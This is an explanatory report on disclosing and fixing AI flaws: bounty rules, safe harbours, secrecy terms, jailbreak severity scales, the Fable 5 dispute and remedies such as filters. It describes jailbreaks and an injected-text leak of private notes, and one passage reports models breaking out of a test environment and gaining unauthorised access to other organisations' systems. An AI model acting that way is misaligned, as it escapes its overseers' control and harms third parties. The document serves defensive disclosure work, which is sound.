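| --- | --- |
| System | The assistant's Android app, with the model and app versions, used in Ireland on 3 November |
| Problem | A second person obtained text from the account holder's private notes |
| Expected behaviour | Only the account holder can see the notes |
| Frequency | 11 leaks in 20 attempts under the same conditions |
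| Data involved | Invented notes in two test accounts that the researcher owns |
| Known harm | None, but the researcher cannot see whether it has happened to other users |
| Evidence | Links to the sessions; steps to reproduce the leak, through the secure form only |
| Other systems | Two other developers' assistants also leak; both received reports today |
| Publication | Nothing public yet; the researcher would like to publish after a fix and agree on a date |
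| Contact | Name, email address and time zone |

The invented notes let the researcher prove the leak without reading anyone's private data. Anthropic, for example, tells researchers to avoid accessing other people's data and to report any accidental access.

A report's eligibility for a bounty may depend on how often the problem occurs. If hostile text from a third party causes an OpenAI agent to leak a user's data, the safety bounty covers the problem only if it happens at least 50% of the time. Eleven leaks in 20 attempts is 55%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%. Even 55 leaks in 100 attempts would not establish whether the true rate is above half. If the third developer's assistant leaked in only three of 20 attempts, it would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold, yet a leak that affects 15% of attempts is still very serious. Such a threshold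 is useful for deciding which reports to pay for, but problems that fall below it can still need fixing.

The researcher may also not know why the notes leaked. If the cause is a fault in access permissions, OpenAI directs the report to its security bounty program instead. Anthropic's security policy covers technical vulnerabilities in its systems but excludes adversarial testing of its models, and to an outsider this leak could look like a flaw in either the systems or the model. He should describe what he saw and let the developer determine the cause.

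He then has to send the report three times. Anthropic asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. Three reports are manageable, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. For now, it is probably safest to use each developer's own security form and send a copy to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, so that someone outside the three companies knows the leaks are connected.

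## Legal protection, secrecy and payment for people who report flaws

To write the report about leaked notes, the researcher deliberately made three companies' assistants misbehave, then sent the companies the evidence under his own name. Any of them could decide from that evidence that he had broken its rules.

### What a good-faith tester risks

The most likely penalty for someone looking for flaws is losing their account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. An automatic filter can't easily distinguish a careful test from real misuse. Terms of use may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a script that asks a model the same question 100 times might well count as the latter. Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading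 of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A ban takes effect immediately, without a court order, and stops the researcher from checking whether the company has fixed the flaw. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a comparison of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected outside testers.

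Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Asking a public chat assistant a question would be hard to describe as hacking, but obtaining notes from a stranger's account might qualify, which is one reason to use test accounts. The Justice Department has a policy that protects good-faith security researchers. CyberScoop reports that the bounty platform HackerOne has pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems. The answer would matter most to someone who tests whether an AI system gives wrong doses, since that is hard to call security research.

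The other US law that worries testers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the legal conditions are met. A petition for an exemption to protect AI researchers failed in October 2024.

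According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the researchers were refused an exemption because Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, found that the harms they described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes that reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it suggests that common methods of testing AI do not break section 1201. But it also means that a copyright exemption would not have stopped the account bans. The U.S. Copyright Office published proposals for the next round of exemptions on 28 October 2026, and exemptions from that round will run from October 2027.

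### What a safe harbour must cover

A developer can remove some of these risks by offering a safe harbour, although testers need more than a promise not to sue. HackerOne defines a safe harbour as a statement that the organisation authorises good-faith researchers and will not take legal action against them.

| Risk | What the developer should promise | What the promise cannot cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
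| Account suspension | Testing within the rules does not breach the terms of use, and staff will reverse any automatic ban | Accounts with other companies |
| Anti-hacking claims | The tester has authorisation for the listed systems and methods | Systems that somebody else owns; a prosecutor's decision |
| Copyright claims | The tester may get around technical protections for the purpose of the test | Claims by other copyright owners |
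| Breach of contract | The disclosure policy overrides any conflicting terms | The tester's contracts with an employer or a deployer |
| A lawsuit by a third party | The developer will confirm that it authorised the work | Whether the court accepts this as a defence |

The best official model for such a clause is in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued in July with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British security bodies. In its sample wording, the supplier "will consider your research to be authorized", will not recommend or pursue legal action, and will make the authorisation known if a third party sues. The sample doesn't mention accounts. This omission matters little for ordinary software, which testers can often run on their own machines, but someone testing a model on the developer's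 servers cannot continue without an account.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 contain a narrower safe harbour. The company will not pursue legal action over research that follows the policy if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. Anthropic doesn't expressly authorise the research in the clause, promise to keep accounts open or offer to speak up for researchers if a third party sues them. It also reserves the right to reveal a researcher's name if a court orders it to. Because the rules exclude jailbreaks, someone who emails Anthropic about one can't be sure that the safe harbour applies.

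A clause copied from software security can also rule out the repeated trials needed to test a model. CISA's examples of activities a supplier may prohibit include "repeatedly accessing the system", and CISA and Anthropic both want researchers to exploit a flaw no more than they need to prove that it exists. One successful attempt is enough to show that a login page is broken, but a useful report on a model gives a failure rate, and the researcher with the leaked notes needed 20 attempts for a rough estimate. A safe harbour for AI should therefore permit repeated trials on the tester's own accounts, perhaps up to a stated number.

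HackerOne (2026) has published a standard clause, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, that organisations can adopt to authorise testing of AI systems. A shared clause would spare researchers from comparing every company's wording, but it protects them only if the developer has adopted it and its programme covers the flaw. No company can bind prosecutors or authorise anyone to possess illegal images. If the leaked notes had belonged to a real user, she could still have complained about the researcher who read them, even if a clause had authorised the test.

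### The proposal of March 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes a fuller arrangement, with duties for testers as well as developers. Testers would send standard flaw reports and follow rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI summarises as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly.

In return, developers would promise not to sue or ban people who keep to the rules. As Longpre and Appel describe it, a company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. A company that wanted to sue would therefore need evidence of a violation, whereas under Anthropic's "sole determination" wording the company's own opinion is enough.

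Each developer would also run a dedicated reporting programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. People could report anonymously and still talk to the developer while it reproduced and repaired the flaw, which an ordinary email address does not allow. A shared coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected.

Developers have adopted parts of this, mostly those that require them to give up the least control. Researchers have built the standard report, FLARE-AI, but the large developers still use their own forms. OpenAI came closest to the broad scope with the safety bounty it opened in March 2026. Besides the listed kinds of abuse, OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if it can take specific steps to fix them. An answer that gives a wrong dose might qualify, but a general tendency to flatter users probably wouldn't, because it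 has no discrete fix.

Legal protection has changed less. Anthropic's safe harbour was already in its disclosure policy dated 14 February 2025, a month before the proposal, so it can't have been a response. Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI include an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and Google has told security researchers that they can rely on it when they report problems through feedback buttons. This reduces their risk of breaking the usage rules, but it is not a promise that Google won't sue.

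### Open programmes, invited bounties and contests

The terms a tester gets depend heavily on the type of programme. An open programme takes reports from almost anyone, an invitation-only bounty accepts selected applicants, and a contest runs for a short time on a set target.

| Programme | Who may take part | Scope | Pay | Freedom to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open: Anthropic's security bounty | Anyone not under US sanctions | Infrastructure and code, no jailbreaks | Yes, for the first report of a flaw | After Anthropic confirms the timing in writing |
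| Open: Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Anyone | Jailbreaks of the Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks | None | After agreeing on the timing |
| Open: Google's AI reward programme | The public | Security and abuse flaws in AI products, no jailbreaks | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | After reasonable notice |
| Invited: Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
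| Invited: OpenAI's bio bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | $50,000 | Under a secrecy agreement |
| Contest: Google's AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Invited researchers | AI products | Over $400,000 in total | Probably Google's usual rule |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports Google's maximum reward, and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives the figure for Tokyo.

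Rewards for reporting dangerous jailbreaks have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its first model-safety bounty (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024) and up to $25,000 in a later one (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Rewards may have risen partly because Anthropic, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount, sees a risk that people without a well-paid legitimate channel will sell jailbreaks on the black market.

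Contests can produce many reports in a short time. The Tokyo event brought in more than 70, which earned an average of roughly $5,700 each. In the first year of Google's public rewards for generative AI, researchers sent over 140 reports and earned about $360 per report. Google had invited experienced people to Tokyo and may have paid them on a different scale, so the difference in average payment doesn't reflect the quality of the reports alone. It is still a strong argument for holding such events.

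A contest also lets a developer test a safeguard before relying on it. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where participants tried to get past new filters. But a person who finds a flaw a week after the contest closes gets nothing from it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want programmes to run all year. The two invited bounties already do, since both are now permanent and accept applications at any time.

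CISA advises suppliers to let the public take part in vulnerability disclosure, without conditions such as nationality or age, and to set the widest possible scope, because attackers will ignore any boundary a company draws. Its guidance covers security vulnerabilities in software and online services, so a developer could fairly argue that it was not written for biological weapons. Anthropic gives accepted participants harmful biological questions to test with, and it is reasonable to check who receives them.

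### Silence as a condition of payment

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object more to the secrecy that follows vetting than to the vetting itself. They argue that the bounties for chemical and biological jailbreaks require silence with no end date, which prevents researchers from warning governments or other developers. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and for governments. Both would benefit from looser terms, but the companies' own pages mostly support their claims.

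Participants in the Anthropic programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or details of the filters. The programme page sets no end date for this restriction and makes no exception for authorities or competitors. Anthropic may store, share and publish what participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

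OpenAI's terms are just as broad. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the secrecy agreement. The July 2026 announcement of the permanent programme states only that applicants will sign an agreement. The scope may have changed, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it has.

Both bounties fall short of what CISA advises. It tells suppliers to avoid "blanket disclosure restrictions", such as secrecy agreements, and to check that any outside company running their bounty doesn't use such agreements to prohibit coordinated disclosure.

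Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who is not accepted to a bounty, or refuses to sign a secrecy agreement, has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak of this kind to developers. This is partly wrong, because Anthropic has a public form for biological jailbreaks, and the page mentions no secrecy agreement. But Anthropic doesn't promise a reply, payment or legal protection there. The complaint seems fully justified at xAI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response.

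In summer 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after reports of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can submit other jailbreaks of this kind. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without a secrecy agreement, participants may publish once they have agreed on the timing, and they may tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

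Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The timing supports them, but the difference may also exist because cybersecurity already had disclosure norms that its researchers would expect Anthropic to follow, while biology had nothing similar. The cyber channel shows that Anthropic can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without requiring permanent silence from the people who send them. It is too new to show whether researchers will send good reports without pay.

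### The developers' case

There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works. Anyone who can copy text may be able to use a published jailbreak within minutes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting one before the developer has blocked it could help people who want dangerous information. An old software exploit is useless against a patched program, but instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous stay dangerous after the model stops giving them. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret for ever, but not to stop researchers from ever revealing that the jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

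Developers' staff also have to review many reports that lead to no changes. In the first year that Google paid for reports of flaws in generative AI, about one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that in its other programmes. After a later surge in AI-assisted reports, Google cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former level, according to SecurityWeek, though it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

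Even an honest, well-written report can take a lot of work to check. Google's staff explain that when a model doesn't reproduce a reported answer, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the answer appears once in a hundred attempts. If the answer appears at that rate and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Staff would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

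These costs justify strict evidence rules and paying only the first reporter, but not secrecy. Secrecy probably makes duplicate reports more common, because researchers cannot find out what others have already reported.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports to avoid legal liability. A developer that documents a danger creates a record that a future plaintiff could use to prove negligence, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody acknowledge the report. The incentive is real, but the essay gives no example of a developer that ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

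### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty because their harm is hard to assess and duplicates are hard to recognise. It adds that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all. Google's criteria have also excluded harmful answers that people can already find elsewhere (Google, 2023).

That last exclusion is sensible, but the other arguments are weaker for the most dangerous cases. Google's point about the single session holds for a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, but if the jailbreak produces help with a weapon, the victims are people outside the session.

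OpenAI and Anthropic have also found a workable way to judge such reports. They set fixed biological questions and pay for a method that gets the model to answer across the set. Staff must still decide whether two methods are the same, so Google's problem with duplicates remains, and Anthropic leaves that decision to its own discretion. But both companies evidently find the problem manageable enough to offer tens of thousands of dollars.

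Even if the supply of jailbreaks is infinite, reports can be useful without the developer blocking every one, because blocking the easy ones makes the next one harder to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and they dispute Google's view that repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. If they are right, a single good report could be more useful than Google's argument implies.

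Google's reasons therefore justify limiting payment better than they justify refusing reports. Google said in 2024 that it would offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, which would help it learn how to judge them. Everyone else has to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and received no acknowledgement, could not track their reports, and had nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. CISA advises suppliers to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook them.

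### Would a time-limited embargo work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that secrecy agreements still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Researchers could also notify governments and send the jailbreak to other affected developers straight away.

Suppose an accepted participant in one developer's bounty finds a universal jailbreak for biological questions that also works on models from two other companies. Under Anthropic's current terms, she would need consent before warning the other two companies. Under the proposal, with a 60-day embargo, she tells all three developers on the first day. The first blocks the jailbreak in three weeks and the second in seven. The third has released its model for anyone to download and can't change copies already downloaded.

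On day 60 she publishes the names of the models, the kind of harm and how long each company took, but not the prompt or the answers. The public can then see which developer was slow, but attackers also learn that the third company's model has a weakness, which may encourage some of them to look for it. Waiting for a complete fix would make the embargo permanent, though, because that company will never have one. The end date has to apply even when a complete fix is impossible, and a developer shouldn't be able to extend it alone.

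The exceptions can also increase the risk of a leak, since CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. If, hypothetically, each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak, the chance of a leak would be 6% with three recipients and 33% with 20. This is a reason to prefer a short list of named recipients to a general right to tell "affected parties".

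Governments also rarely need the working prompt. A summary of the danger and the models affected would be enough for most officials, and the developers could supply the rest on request. For cyber jailbreaks, it matters which agency receives the details. The NSA, which helped write the July guidance (NSA, 2026), is part of the US intelligence community, and a foreign developer might doubt that it would use a jailbreak only for defence. An agreement could name a defensive body, such as a national computer emergency response team, as the default recipient.

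Much of the compromise already exists in Anthropic's own rules for other flaws. Its security bounty lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and Anthropic sets time limits for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software, unless it has a compelling security reason to wait. But researchers in the security bounty must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and the rules set no deadline for giving it. Under CISA's guidance, suppliers should state a time frame for disclosure, which could be a fixed period, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation.

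## Assessing a report, fixing the flaw and warning other developers

The three developers that receive the report about leaked notes each have to check whether the leak is real, decide how serious it is, and choose and test a fix. They also need to keep the researcher informed, because he may publish if he hears nothing.

### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

Staff start by repeating the reporter's steps on the same version of the model and the app. One careful attempt is often enough to confirm or rule out a flaw in ordinary software, but it can be badly misleading with a model. If an assistant leaks notes in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries 20 times has a 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, chance of seeing no leak.

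| True failure rate | Chance that 20 attempts all look normal | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 4% | 19 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty attempts without a leak suggest that the true rate is below about 14%, but a leak of private notes would be serious even at a much lower rate.

More attempts to reproduce the leak don't help if the engineer's setup lacks whatever causes it, such as an account setting or an older version of the model. The original conversation is much more useful in that case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customers' data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days so that staff can research jailbreaks, and admits that this has a real downside with customers. If a report arrives in the sixth week after the conversation, the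 data may no longer be available.

A developer that can't reproduce a flaw should tell the reporter how many times it tried and on which version, rather than just replying "not reproducible". The reporter can then point out, for example, that 20 attempts were too few or that staff tested the wrong app.

### Why software scores fit badly

Security teams usually describe severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how an attacker can reach the weakness and how much exploiting it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The leaked notes would get a fairly high score for lost confidentiality, while the wrong dose for a child would score zero because it affects none of the three. CVSS also has only a crude way to record that an attack works one time in twenty.

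Security teams have found CVSS scores a poor guide even for software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article, cites research which found that using CVSS severity alone to choose what to fix is no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether attackers can reach the affected system. CISA has since stopped basing US agencies' repair deadlines on the score.

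The missing context is probably a bigger problem for general-purpose AI. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's live systems, which is far more dangerous. A developer that sells its model to thousands of businesses may not know what each one has connected it to, so the developer's score can only be a starting point for each deployer.

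### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of a flaw took one of the most capable public models offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around some of these safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

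On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Officials said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new model releases.

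Anthropic then repeated the work in the Amazon report on other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These tests are the best public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. They favour Anthropic, which ran them and had the most to gain from that result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement does not cover the severity of what Amazon had found.

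The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and access returned the next day. Throughout, the two sides had no agreed scale for rating the jailbreak.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale within days, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it on 4 July. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of its Mythos models, are helping to develop it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four criteria:

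| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The output significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
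| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Staff add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, staff may raise the level, for example if no quick remedy exists or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

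The capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month, before any other tool could, would have scored highly, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner now detects it. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon report would presumably also score zero.

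Measuring against existing tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But a developer's score also improves whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the world is no safer. The discoverability criterion has a similar weakness. A jailbreak scores lower, and may get lower priority, if the researcher who found it keeps it confidential, even though someone else may have found it independently, as happened with the PHP vulnerability that Calif and Wiz both found.

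CNAS proposes that government agencies apply four different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people could obtain it, and its "depth". Depth means whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer, through a whole conversation, or while an agent carries out a long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, which would be a useful addition now that people use models as agents.

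In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria. If the Forum's members adopt it, a researcher could expect several large developers to give a jailbreak roughly the same rating.

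None of these jailbreak scales would help assess the pharmacy's wrong dose. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It is still a security score, though it covers problems such as tampered training data and agents that pursue the wrong goals.

### Developers as their own graders

A company that rates the severity of flaws in a model it sells has a conflict of interest, even if it uses a scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Many of the scoring rules are secret and differ between companies, so one developer may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another barely reacts. Developers dispute severity ratings even from FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, which has better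 access than most outsiders. They also decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

The essay gives no example of a jailbreak that a developer demonstrably scored too low, but such examples would be hard to find while the scoring rules are secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let reporters appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published totals.

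That seems a small burden to accept for credibility. The Fable 5 case shows that an outside judge can also get severity wrong, since the government appears to have overreacted. But it also shows why developers should want an independent assessment, because in June Anthropic had only its own tests to offer.

Outsiders can also compare models directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. But a model that withstands one set of tests can still fail another. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

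### Choosing a remedy

Developers can rarely fix a model by editing a few lines of code, so they choose among imperfect remedies and often combine several. The speeds below are approximate.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the model's instructions | Hours | May alter unrelated answers | Weak, because the model may not follow them every time |
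| Add or retrain a filter | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Until someone finds a request it misses |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | May change other behaviour, so staff must test everything again | Longer, but the flaw may return in a later model |
| Restrict what the system can reach | Hours to weeks | Makes the product less useful | As long as the restriction stays in place outside the model |
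| Withdraw a feature or the whole model | Hours | Everyone loses it, including people who used it safely | Complete, but only while the withdrawal lasts |

Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 eighteen days after withdrawing the model. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That is a very good result, but an attacker can retry. If a filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets past the new filter isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Developers can also watch for accounts that keep trying.

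This also causes more false alarms during routine programming. Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones when few requests are malicious. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Anthropic reduces the harm by telling users when the filter blocks a request and sending that request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

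Better filters can improve these numbers but can't make them perfect. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It therefore recommends hard boundaries for agents, which are limits that hold whatever the model does. The pharmacy chain could give its assistant access only to the signed-in customer's records. The assistant might still confuse two people with the same surname, but it couldn't show one of them the other's prescription.

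The wrong dose has no such boundary, because the answer itself is harmful. While retraining the model, the developer could add a filter that sends questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. This would be a nuisance for parents, but probably worth it.

A developer can also limit who has access. CNAS lists identity checks as a possible response, between correcting the safeguards and ending public access. But a company has to build these checks before it needs them. Anthropic could not tell which Fable 5 users were foreign nationals, so a partial ban became a total one within hours.

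### Testing the remedy

Staff should repeat the reporter's original test, try variations of it, and run ordinary requests to count false alarms. If the assistant leaked in 55% of attempts before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards, the fix clearly helped, but the true rate could still be well above 10%. About 300 attempts without a leak would make a rate above 1% unlikely.

The person who found the flaw is often the best person to test the fix, since she knows which variations nearly worked. The developer should also tell her the failure rate before and after the fix, and what the fix doesn't cover. Otherwise she may publicly say the flaw is gone when it has only become rarer.

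### When anyone can download the model

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot add a filter to copies that other people run or take those copies back, so anyone who wants the flawed version can keep it. The developer can release a corrected version, describe the flaw, and ask the websites that distribute the model to replace the old files or attach a warning. FLARE-AI can send reports to these websites as well as to developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Companies that run the model can then add their own filters and restrict its access to data.

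Much of the assessment therefore has to happen before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how researchers trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI o3, which OpenAI did not offer for download. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst misuse, but the researchers were not looking for flaws such as wrong doses, which may only turn up once people use the model.

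### Warning other developers

A finder who tests one product may not know that others share the flaw. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, says reporters usually don't look across all the vendors and the companies that build on their models. CERT/CC can check these companies when a report reaches it through FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University explains that CERT/CC can then assign a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note, so that companies and users the finder never contacted also learn of the problem. This should work well for the leaked notes, but probably not for the wrong dose, which falls outside the CVE programme.

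The largest developers also share information privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or design a test. The Forum designed the scheme to comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

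According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which the Forum says has made their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to publish how much its members share. The Forum plans a trial with developers outside its membership, which would matter a great deal for transferable flaws. xAI, for example, does not currently participate.

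The Frontier Model Forum keeps the scope narrow because it thinks members could send so much that nobody notices the important warnings, or so little that the people who need a warning never get one. It also argues that sharing something with other companies should not trigger a legal duty to report it, since companies would then share less. That incentive is real, but the rule would also benefit the members, and it would allow six competitors to know about a dangerous flaw while the authorities and the public did not.

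A public announcement is sometimes the most effective warning. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*).

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

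Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one set of rules, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release figures on how long it took to fix each model.

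CNAS would give a similar role to CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise publication. Agencies have experts and secure facilities that a new non-profit would lack. But the NSA, as an intelligence agency, might prefer to keep a flaw for its own use. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 already provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

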